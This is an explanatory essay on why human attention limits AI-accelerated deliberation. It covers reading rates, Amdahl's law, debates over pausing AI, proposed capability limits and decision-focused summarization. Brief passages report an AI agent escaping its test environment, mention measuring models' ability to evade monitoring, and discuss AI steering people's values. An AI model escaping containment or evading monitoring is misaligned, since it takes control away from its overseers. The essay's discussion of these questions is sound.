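# Human attention as the limit on AI-accelerated deliberation

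## Why people become the slow step when AI speeds up deliberation

Deliberation is weighing reasons, alone or in a group, to decide what to value or do. A parliament deliberates when it debates a bill, and so does a patient who reads about two treatments before choosing one. Until recently, people did all of this work themselves, from finding and writing down the arguments to reading them and making up their minds. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing part of it. They draft proposals, search for objections and trace the consequences of a plan much faster than any group of people could, but the people who have to make the final decision read no faster than before.

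In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) worked on it together for 88 hours, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). The agents produced 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. One person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time reading to get through them. Nobody has to, because a computer checked the proof. But no computer can do the same for a proposal about how to share a river or what rights to give digital minds, so people who want to settle such questions for themselves have to take in the reasons.

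When AI speeds up deliberation, people run short of attention, the limited time and mental effort they can give to reading, understanding and judging. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the proper depth, and C is the reviewer time available. An office that receives 400 reports a week and needs half an hour for each must find 200 hours, or five full-time reviewers. If AI raises the number of reports to 4,000, the office needs fifty. Training, better tools and hiring all raise C, but more slowly than AI can raise V, and in the meantime reviewers tend to spend less time on each output than it needs. Patent offices provide some evidence of this. When a promotion cuts the hours that examiners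 get for each application, they search less and grant more, and the patents they grant are on average less likely to be valid.

### Reading, understanding and endorsing

AI might speed up three human activities in deliberation: reading, understanding and endorsement. Speeding up one need not speed up the others. Reading means taking in the words, and it is the easiest to measure and to shorten, since people can be given fewer words. Understanding means grasping the reasons well enough to explain them and notice where they fail. Endorsement means accepting a conclusion as one's own, with a real possibility of refusing it. The physical act of endorsing takes a second or two, but people need time to look for faults first, because without that chance they have no real occasion to refuse.

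In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) offer a practical test of understanding, modelled on the thesis defence, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research explain it to an independent auditor without help from AI. They call approval without comprehension "meaningless" and point to how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, measures automation. The company reported that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from start to finish while a person supervises, corrects and approves. This definition doesn't require the person to understand the result, so approval can become much faster even if understanding doesn't.

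A patient who consents to an operation on a surgeon's word, without understanding the surgery, has still done something meaningful, so "meaningless" is probably too strong. But the patient has endorsed the surgeon rather than the reasons for the operation.

Bodkin and colleagues also argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm people long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to follow. Their evidence comes from AI research, where output has grown fastest. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. Comments per line are a rough measure of attention, since a careful reader may have nothing to say. As further evidence, they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he would "barely look at raw code anymore". If they are right, people will fall behind even on material that any one of them could understand with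 enough time.

### The long reflection, in a few years

The shortage matters most for irreversible decisions. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and then "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire" before committing to any one future. He called this the Long Reflection, and the philosopher William MacAskill has also defended the idea. Humanity would use this period to work out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems under rules that later generations could not change. Ord did not mean it as an exact plan, but people often picture it lasting centuries.

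A newer claim is that AI could fit the same work into a much shorter time. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by a member of the research organisation Forethought, argues that computing is getting cheaper and AI more capable, and that once AI can do cognitive work in general, an enormous amount of it can happen quickly. The essay concludes that AI-assisted reflection might at some point make more progress in a few years than people could make in 1,000.

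The claim is easy to believe if "progress" means finding arguments, distinctions and objections. If it means that humanity comes to know what it values, then people still have to hear the arguments and be persuaded by them, and cheaper computing doesn't help with that. One reader commented under the essay that any great reflection would still run at human speed, because AI systems are good at combining what people already know but poor at creative thought. The Navier–Stokes solution makes that reason hard to defend, but the reader's conclusion may still be right because people need time to take in the results.

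### Asymmetric acceleration

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They use two thought experiments to show how this would affect decisions. In the first, everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 happens within a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, the Soviet naval officer who argued against firing a nuclear torpedo, has less than an hour to persuade his captain. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

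That is one participant's recollection, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves point out a flaw in the thought experiment. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same history would run faster and end in the same place. The trouble comes from whatever doesn't speed up, because faster technology in effect slows it down. Their second version therefore keeps the century at its real length but has everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, a tenth of an ordinary waking day. As much happens as before, but people have a tenth of the time to notice it, talk about it and respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this asymmetric acceleration.

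MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that institutions are slow too, since treaties take years to negotiate and terms of office run for fixed periods. People in power will also base their decisions partly on what they learned earlier, so some of the understanding a crisis calls for has to be in place before it begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very capable AI advisers to help significantly, but they still think the speed of human brains and the timetables of institutions will hold back good decisions. The thought experiment can't be used to estimate by how much, because the people in it, who are awake for a hundred minutes a day, have no such advisers.

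### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing gives a way to put numbers on the asymmetry. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl considered how much a machine gains from extra processors when some of the work has to happen one step at a time. In its general form the result is:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

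Suppose a commission takes 100 days to produce a report, with 80 spent on research and drafting and 20 on reading by its members. If AI does the research and drafting ten times faster, those 80 days become 8 and the report takes 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. If AI is a hundred times faster, the report takes 20.8 days, a speedup of 4.8 times. Even infinitely fast AI would leave the 20 days of reading, so the process can't become more than five times faster.

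The same arithmetic applies to the long reflection, if one imagines a version that would take unaided people 1,000 years.

| Share of the original time that stays human | Highest possible speedup | Shortest time for a 1,000-year reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 200 years |
| 5% | 20 | 50 years |
| 1% | 100 | 10 years |
| 0.5% | 200 | 5 years |

To fit the work into five years, people's own part of it can take no more than half of one per cent of the original thousand years. Whether that is possible depends on how much of that time went into finding arguments and how much into absorbing them, which nobody knows. The table also shows that each halving of the human share doubles the maximum speed-up, so the last few human steps are the most tempting to remove. Pistillo and colleagues make this point about the AI companies.

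Those companies already see the effect. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human code review became a new bottleneck. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in real productivity. Outside engineering, too, staff working with AI came up with far more ideas and initiatives than the company could pursue. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later figure from Anthropic, that Claude sessions sit idle for around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. With p at 0.2, the formula implies that an infinitely fast Claude would finish the average session only 1.25 times as fast. But the person may be at lunch or busy with another session during some of the wait, so human thought takes up at most 80% of the time.

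Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but when AI makes arguments almost effortless to produce, there are more of them to read, and the human share of the work grows. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models human effort on a task made up of E decisions. For a fraction ν of them, the "novel" ones, the AI system cannot predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. Total human effort is (ν + c<sub>v</sub> + c<sub>c</sub> + c<sub>d</sub>) × E, where the three c terms are the effort per decision spent on checking, correcting and dividing up the work. A better AI system reduces the effort per decision, but a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, an AI system that correctly guesses 99% of what the person wants reduces human effort from 1.05 units per decision to 0.06. If the number of decisions also grew a thousandfold,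 total human effort would still rise.

Liang acknowledges that this steady growth follows from the model's assumptions and is not an empirical finding. For deliberation, the ways those assumptions can fail are more useful. First, a machine may be able to check the result, as with the Navier–Stokes proof. Second, one general instruction may settle many smaller choices, just as a person who has decided on a principle need not examine every application of it. Third, the AI system may learn what the person wants during the task, which Liang considers the most likely way for the model to be wrong. Deliberation about values can make little use of machine checking, but it can at least partly use the other two, so Amdahl's ceiling does not prove that people must fall behind.

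### How fast people take things in

For a long time textbooks put normal reading speed at about 300 words per minute. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) traced that number to its sources and found little evidence for it. One much-cited table, for instance, seems to rest on ten undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then collected 190 studies from 1901 to 2019, with 18,573 participants, keeping only those in which healthy adults silently read normal text in their own language, for comprehension or for pleasure, with the full text in view. The simple average across the studies was 238 words per minute for non-fiction in English (95% confidence interval 230 to 246). Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute. Reading much faster reduces comprehension.

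The figure of 238 words per minute is generous for people who have to judge proposals. Most of the participants were university students, and in one study that also tested people from outside the university, the students read 248 words per minute and the others 218. Brysbaert also left out studies in which people read to retain facts, though reading to judge a proposal is more like studying for an exam than reading a magazine. In an older theory, the psychologist Ronald Carver put reading speed at 200 words per minute for learning a text and 138 for memorising it. Brysbaert found no support for Carver's idea of distinct reading "gears", apart from the difference between reading and scanning, so these two figures are only a rough indication of how much slower careful reading might be.

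The second human rate is harder to interpret. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. The estimate is based on how many different actions a person could have carried out in a given time. A skilled typist manages 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits per second. To exclude finger speed, the paper also considers people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. It has some 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible arrangements, or 65 bits, so he took it in at nearly 12 bits per second. Champions at memorising a shuffled deck of cards reach about 18 bits per second,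 and champions at memorising binary digits reach about 5.

Zheng and Meister try to answer several objections. One is that some people seem to have photographic memories. They reply that such people would win every memory contest, but the actual winners stay near 10 bits per second. Another objection is that a single glance delivers a scene full of detail. Zheng and Meister call this an illusion, since sight is sharp only near the centre of gaze and people fill in the rest by moving their eyes. A third is that the brain absorbs a great deal unconsciously. They answer with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' brains adapted to the stripes, but Zheng and Meister calculate that they learned about two bits in doing so.

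These replies deal with claims of vastly higher rates but do less to defend the number 10 itself. Zheng and Meister's own list of measurements gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading English and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. The result also depends on what one counts, because they treat the force and exact timing of each keystroke as noise. A bit measures how surprising a signal is, which has little to do with how much a thought matters. The figure is best taken as a rough magnitude, but it does suggest where the limit lies. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can together pass on about 1.6 billion bits per second. If the gap is anything like as large as Zheng and Meister estimate, better screens or faster ways of showing text will gain people very little, because the bottleneck comes after the eye.

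### How much compression a week of reading requires

The compression ratio measures this problem. It is the length of the full material divided by the length of what a person reads. Someone who reads for an entire 40-hour working week at 238 words per minute gets through about 571,000 words (40 × 60 × 238). If AI systems have produced 10 million words of deliberation on a question, that person needs a compression ratio of about 17.5. For a billion words, the ratio is about 1,750.

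Compressing a 90,000-word book by a ratio of 17.5 leaves about 5,100 words, the length of a long magazine article. A ratio of 1,750 leaves 51 words, roughly the length of a blurb. The ratio for the Navier–Stokes agents' output would be around 170,000, counting three quarters of a word per token, which would reduce the same book to about half a word.

Differences in reading speed change these figures by roughly a factor of two. Across the usual range of 175 to 300 words per minute, the compression ratio for 10 million words runs from about 24 down to 14, and at Carver's memorising speed it is 30. How people spend the week matters about as much, since a reader who gives half of it to discussion and reconsideration needs twice the compression. A group of 1,750 people could divide up a billion words and finish in a week, but each of them would have read only one part in 1,750 and would have to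 take the others' word for the rest.

There are four competing responses to ratios like these. One is to delay decisions until people have caught up with the reasons for them. Another is to condense what people read to fit the time they have. A third is to delegate to trusted proxies, which are people, bodies or AI systems that deliberate or vote on someone else's behalf. The most far-reaching is handoff, the transfer of most high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems.

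## The case for letting human pace set the limit

Some institutions already delay decisions so that people have time to consider them. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution only by adopting the same text twice, with a general election in between. Voters get months to hear the arguments, and they can replace the members before the final vote. People who want human pace to set the limit propose a similar rule for decisions that AI helps prepare. AI systems could work on the question at any speed, but nobody would take an irreversible step until the people responsible for it had understood the reasons and had a real chance to refuse.

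One argument for letting human pace set the limit follows from asymmetric acceleration. If events speed up and human thought doesn't, people have to choose before they understand. Another argument comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money and his writing on AI safety. His argument would apply even if everyone had a capable, well-meaning AI adviser.

### How aligned AI could lead people astray

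In a 2018 essay, *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai argued that an aligned AI system, one that reliably tries to do what the people it serves intend, could still corrupt human values by accident. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those in their training, and Dai sees no reason to think human values are different. People formed their moral reactions in a fairly narrow range of situations. If AI quickly gave them enormous power, or put them in situations nobody had faced before, their moral development might not keep up, and their moral judgments might become more or less random. An AI system that searched for whatever a person wants most could also find something like an optical illusion, an option the person finds irresistible but would reject on calmer reflection.

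Speed makes these problems worse because people need time to test a new moral view. Someone who comes to one over ten years can try living by it and argue with friends who disagree. They wouldn't have time to do either if they went through a dozen such changes in a month, with an AI adviser supplying the reasons. In an exchange with Dai, another commenter described how a person might use an AI system to modify both the system and himself, with each change making the next one look sensible.

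Dai would therefore prefer to pause AI development and use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that people are better able to solve the underlying philosophical problems. One of these is what makes a philosophical argument good, which people would need to know before they could train a machine to recognise good arguments.

Dai has also suggested that AI could speed up philosophy and strategic thinking much more than science and technology, because scientists have to wait for experiments. He was tentative about this and unsure what followed from it. If he is right, people trying to keep up may have many new arguments about values to assess before they have as many new medicines or machines. Experiments also expose mistakes, and philosophers have no equivalent test. If a bad argument about what matters is as persuasive as a good one, readers can catch it only by examining it closely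 themselves, which they will have little time to do.

Dai's position rests on an analogy between people and machine-learning systems, and nobody has measured the effect he fears. It also leaves the hard questions to people, whom Dai considers terrible at strategy and philosophy. Others share this low opinion of people but conclude that AI should handle those questions because it would decide better. Dai replies that at least some groups of people have made philosophical progress over time, while making an AI system philosophically competent looks like a hard, unsolved problem. If a pause is impossible, he would most want good strategic advice from AI, though he worries about how decision-makers would know when to trust it.

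### Decoupling deliberation from competition

Anyone who pauses to think risks losing to a rival who doesn't. In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way around this, which he called decoupling deliberation from competition. He imagined two parties, Alice and Bob, who compete for influence and disagree about what the world should be like. If they do the competing themselves, they tend to adopt whatever beliefs help them win, and they hand power to whichever AI system is available first. They could agree to stop competing while they think, but they would have to halt economic development as well as war, since growth now brings an advantage later.

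Christiano would have Alice and Bob each hand the competition over to an aligned AI system, which earns money, fights if it has to and keeps its owner safe. Alice's system doesn't need to know her final values to do this, because money and security are useful for almost any goal. Meanwhile, Alice can think and talk at an ordinary human speed for as long as she needs. Once she knows what she wants, she tells the system how to use the influence it has built up. If Bob makes up his mind ten years before she does, he gains nothing at her expense, because her system has been competing all along.

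The plan works only if both AI systems are aligned, compete about equally well, and can shield their owners from whatever happens around them. Christiano also pointed out difficulties that would remain even then. Alice has to talk to other people in order to deliberate, but they could use those conversations to manipulate her, and her AI system can't block all persuasion without cutting her off. Bargaining could also become harder. While neither side knows who will end up stronger, both have a reason to promise each other fair treatment. If the AI systems compete at full speed while their owners talk slowly, everyone will know who won before the owners reach an agreement, and the winner will have less reason to make one.

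In the comments, Dai questioned whether people can think well without competition. He argued that the intellectual standards of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and match European living standards. Without that pressure, standards of argument might drift as clothing fashions do. Much of what people think and say also serves to win status and allies, and Dai asked what would happen to that motive once AI systems did the competing. Christiano agreed that competition keeps people honest to some extent and found losing it a scary prospect, but he saw little evidence that societies slide backwards permanently.

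Dai also guessed that humanity will lose more than half of the future's potential value through bad deliberation. Christiano guessed that it will lose 10% through mistakes that the wisest living people could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. He worried most about people locking in a view too early, and he favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI might make possible. Neither had data behind these figures, but even Christiano's total, a fifth of all future value, would be an enormous loss.

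Another commenter asked whether flesh-and-blood people could deliberate fast enough to matter, since rivals might start a race to settle space in the meantime. Christiano accepted that human deliberation is slow; he had pictured it lasting at least ten years, perhaps up to a generation, but conceded that this might be unrealistic. His tentative best guess was that the parties would very quickly reach agreements protecting people from falling behind, and that people would then deliberate over years or decades. Decoupling would then still require some very fast decisions at the start, when people understand the situation least.

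### What a year of delay costs

In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated what humanity loses by developing slowly. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, could support about 10<sup>38</sup> human lives per century if minds can run on computers. By that count, humanity loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives for each second it delays settling the supercluster.

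This looks like a powerful argument for haste, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Suppose the future could last T years and each year is worth about the same. A delay of d years then loses a share d/T of the total. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by Δp gains a share of about Δp. The delay is worth it as long as

d < Δp × T

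If T is a billion years, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years (0.01 × 1 billion). Christiano used a similar figure in his exchange with the commenters, where he estimated that each year of delay loses about a billionth of the future's value.

The result holds only if future lives count as much as present ones, bringing more happy people into existence is good, and the value of lives adds up without limit. Other ethical assumptions give very different answers. If welfare loses 1% of its weight for each year it lies in the future, a year's delay reduces the total value by about 1%. If only people alive today count, the loss depends on how many of them die during the delay. Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. The last row of the table is based on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of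 those deaths.

| Whose welfare counts | Value lost per year of delay | Longest delay worth a one-point cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, equally, for a billion years | 0.0000001% | 10 million years |
| Everyone's, discounted by 1% a year | 1% | 1 year |
| Only that of people alive today | 0.75% | 16 months |

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has experienced the human toll in the last row himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still calls for slower progress.

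The case for a centuries-long reflection thus depends on something close to Bostrom's ethics. A delay of a year or two is much easier to defend, since it is justified on every row if it lowers the risk by more than about two percentage points. But Bostrom's sums are about existential risk, so they support waiting to deliberate only if people would use the time well and if settling on the wrong values would waste much of the future, as Dai and Christiano both believe.

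### Emergencies, Hanson's critique and the problem of rivals

Waiting can be dangerous, because a pandemic or a war could strike before people have finished thinking. Ord, who proposed the Long Reflection, put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, with AI accounting for one in ten. If a pause removed the AI risk, about one in fifteen would remain. At a constant rate, that is roughly 0.7% over a ten-year wait and 50% over a thousand-year one. That is why Ord put safety before reflection. A ten-year pause would therefore have to lower the risk from AI by at least 0.7 percentage points to offset the risk of waiting.

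Some decisions can't wait even a week. The usual reply is to slow down only the irreversible ones and make the rest quickly. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. The blockade left time to negotiate and could be lifted afterwards. But some decisions are both urgent and irreversible, and delay can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a drug arrives. A rule that human pace sets the limit therefore needs an emergency exception, and governments that find deliberation inconvenient will be tempted to declare emergencies.

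The economist Robin Hanson argued against the long reflection in a 2021 essay titled *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He argued that forbidding only a few irreversible steps wouldn't work, because many small, local choices add up within decades to changes that are impractical to undo. To prevent such changes for centuries, the world would need a government far stronger and more intrusive than it needs to prevent nuclear war. People who grew up under that government would get used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could block it, and the reflection might go on forever.

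Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, quotes a suggestion by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that would partly solve this problem. Reflection may not be a distinct phase, and people might instead keep reflecting far into the future, taking up new questions as they arise. Nobody would then have to freeze the world or decide when to unfreeze it. Christiano's decoupling also avoids the freeze, because the economy keeps growing while people think. Hanson's argument is most convincing against a reflection that lasts centuries, and he allowed that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible. But AI makes even a short pause more demanding. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a century's worth of technology could arrive in a decade, a five-year pause would hold back about fifty years of change.

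Competition between countries is the most immediate obstacle. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to slow down without stopping. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown has to be international. He would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious, then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. Both men accept that a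 country can't slow down for long on its own. They disagree about how much time safety requires, and nobody has strong evidence on that question.

### Agreed limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman asked the leading AI companies to accept common limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable it "becomes relative to people" and for requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman's reason is close to Dai's. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding", as quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Altman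 added that the limits can rise as human capabilities grow, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Under this scheme, Dai's plan to enhance human intelligence would also allow more capable AI.

The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that shares its title with the essay. That is a fair description of the text, which would not yet restrict anyone, but it is too harsh on OpenAI's record. The company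 paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment.

Altman and Brockman favour using perplexity as a common yardstick, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of writing. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight each time has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss.

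Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. His main objection is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for doing well. His figures, reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, show that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) similarly concludes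 from OpenAI's own data that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

Kaplan also warned that companies could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it treats any text containing a Z as impossible, but it could be as capable as its developers like. Kaplan's remaining worry was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. He proposed also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

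Ivanov also estimated how much a cap on perplexity would slow AI progress. Across 19 models whose weights anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year on a standard index, while the best such models improved by 13.3 points a year. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% to 75% of the current speed). The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a cap would probably put more effort into the later stages of training.

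Even a perfect measure of AI ability would protect human deliberation only in part. A limit on ability might keep each AI argument simple enough for people to follow, but it would not limit the number of arguments. A company could run ten thousand copies of a model that stays just under the limit. If Bodkin and colleagues are right that volume will overwhelm people before difficulty does, the proposed limits address the later problem. The first threshold also concerns monitoring, and a company's engineers may be able to monitor a model well while the public doesn't know the reasons for a decision.

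Waiting periods act on time more directly. Amodei has proposed that a company should not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days after training it. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty. Someone who read full-time for two months would get through about 5 million words, or 1/20,000 of what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote in 88 hours. For now, Anthropic has committed to a 14-day trial period, which Lifland expects to gain about two weeks if the company continues it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

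The companies also intend the time for their own safety work. Landymore reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Better alignment would help everyone, but it would not give citizens or legislators more time to weigh a decision. To do that, a government would have to delay the decision itself, as Sweden does with changes to its constitution, by requiring a minimum time between the publication of an AI-prepared proposal and any irreversible vote on it. Such a rule would work however AI ability is measured, and one country could adopt it alone for its own laws. It would not bind a rival government or a company, and a legislature with six months to read 10 million words would still need someone to summarize them.

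## The case for compressing what people have to read

Ministers rarely read the whole of what they sign. Officials read the drafts, forecasts and objections, and the minister decides from a few pages. People who favour compression want AI to do the officials' reading for everyone. A legislator or a citizen would still make the decision, and could still refuse, but would read only what the decision requires.

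Much of any deliberation turns out not to matter, because anyone who works on a hard question, human or machine, produces false starts, repetition and points that later arguments overtake. If a thousand AI agents study a plan for sharing a river, a farmer downstream needs to know only what the plan would do to her water, what the best objection to it is and where the agents disagreed. A compression ratio of 1,750 does her no harm if the missing words couldn't have changed her mind. Compression also avoids the main difficulty with a pause, because a parliament can adopt it without asking its rivals to do the same.

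### The decision test

A summary is good enough when it leads to the decision the reader would have made after reading everything. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, call this property decision faithfulness. In simplified form it is:

f(summary) ≈ f(full text)

Here f is whatever turns a text into a decision, such as a doctor's judgment. Hsu and Tan give the example of assessing a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer. An ordinary summary of the medical notes may mention a knee injury, which has no bearing on the cancer.

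The right length for a summary therefore depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a 40,000-word survey of an old factory contains the sentence "The title deeds forbid anyone to live on the site." A 400-word summary covers the roof, the drains and the price, but omits the deeds. A buyer who wants to build flats would go ahead after reading the summary and regret it, when the ten-word sentence alone would have stopped him. For a buyer who wants a warehouse, the summary works well and the ten-word sentence is useless.

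Hsu and Tan tested compression on restaurant reviews. They trained a model to predict a restaurant's average rating after fifty reviews from the text of the first ten (about 1,600 tokens). They then gave the model summaries of about 50 tokens and measured how much its predictions changed from those based on the full text. With two standard summarizers, the typical change was about 0.6 stars, no better than with randomly chosen sentences. With summaries built for this prediction task, it was about 0.02 stars.

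The same model chose the sentences and scored the result, which makes the second figure look better than it should. In a fairer test, people read summaries for two restaurants with equal ratings so far and guessed which would do better later. Only the decision-focused summaries helped them beat chance. No group read all the reviews, because people in the pilot studies found them overwhelming, so the trial can't show whether the summaries led to the same guesses as the full text.

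Few developers apply the test. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), which extends it to financial texts, observes that even recent compression methods are designed mainly to improve task performance or general summary scores. A later section covers how much real summaries leave out.

A summary can also pass this test without giving the reader any reasons. A note that says only "vote yes" passes whenever yes is the right answer and the reader follows the advice, but like the patient who takes a surgeon's word, she has endorsed only the adviser. A summary should therefore also include the reasons that would have persuaded her in the full text. Hsu and Tan's method partly does this, since it also tries to match the spread of opinion in the source. For example, a summary of five glowing reviews and five furious ones should show that split instead of sounding lukewarm.

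### Ways to shorten and organise the material

Recursive summarization means making summaries of summaries. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how OpenAI used it in 2021 to summarize whole books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A 90,000-word book makes 60 pieces of that size. If the model cuts each piece to a tenth of its length, 9,000 words remain, which make six pieces. A second round leaves 900 words, and a third leaves 90.

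Summarizing a book in steps is still useful, even though current models can take in the whole book at once, because a person can check any one step by reading 1,500 words. Checking a summary made in a single pass means reading the book. But losses accumulate over the steps. If each round of summarizing has a 90% chance of keeping a decisive point, the point has only a 73% chance of surviving three rounds.

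Having the full text doesn't guarantee a good summary either. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), two models summarized famous books both from the text and from memory. AI judges generally preferred the summaries written from the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other works they often preferred the ones written from memory. Both models are now old, and newer ones may handle such books well. Still, a model can't summarize a newly written proposal from memory.

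A layered document puts a short brief on top and lets the reader open the detail beneath it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a version called deep briefing. The AI system first asks the user about the decision and gathers information, then works out options and looks for their weak points. It then writes a brief that presents the best options, the trade-offs between them and how confident the system is about each point. The reader can expand any part, or change an assumption and have the system redo the analysis. If a 1,000-word brief sits on top of fifty chapters of 2,000 words each, a reader who picks three chapters to read in full reads 7,000 words out of 101,000, a compression ratio of about 14.

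Extraction picks out the few points that determine a decision and quotes them unchanged. Hsu and Tan's program builds its summary one sentence at a time. At each step it tries the remaining sentences and keeps the one that best preserves the prediction the model makes from the full text, without repeating what is already in the summary. The program could learn from thousands of other restaurants, but nobody has thousands of past decisions about the rights of digital minds. An AI system would therefore have to work out which facts would reverse the decision if they were false, and ask the reader which of them she cares about.

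Software can sort many people's opinions by who agrees with whom. Polis, an open-source platform, asks participants to write short statements and vote on one another's. It then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which unite them. Suppose 80% of the participants are drivers and 20% are cyclists. A proposal for more parking wins 90% of the drivers and 10% of the cyclists, or 74% overall. A proposal for better street lighting wins 70% of each group. Parking gets more votes overall, but a reader who sees the groups separately learns that only lighting has majority support in both. Polis also limits how much each person can post and has no direct replies, which makes quarrels harder to start. However, a vote on a one-line statement records little of the voter's reasoning.

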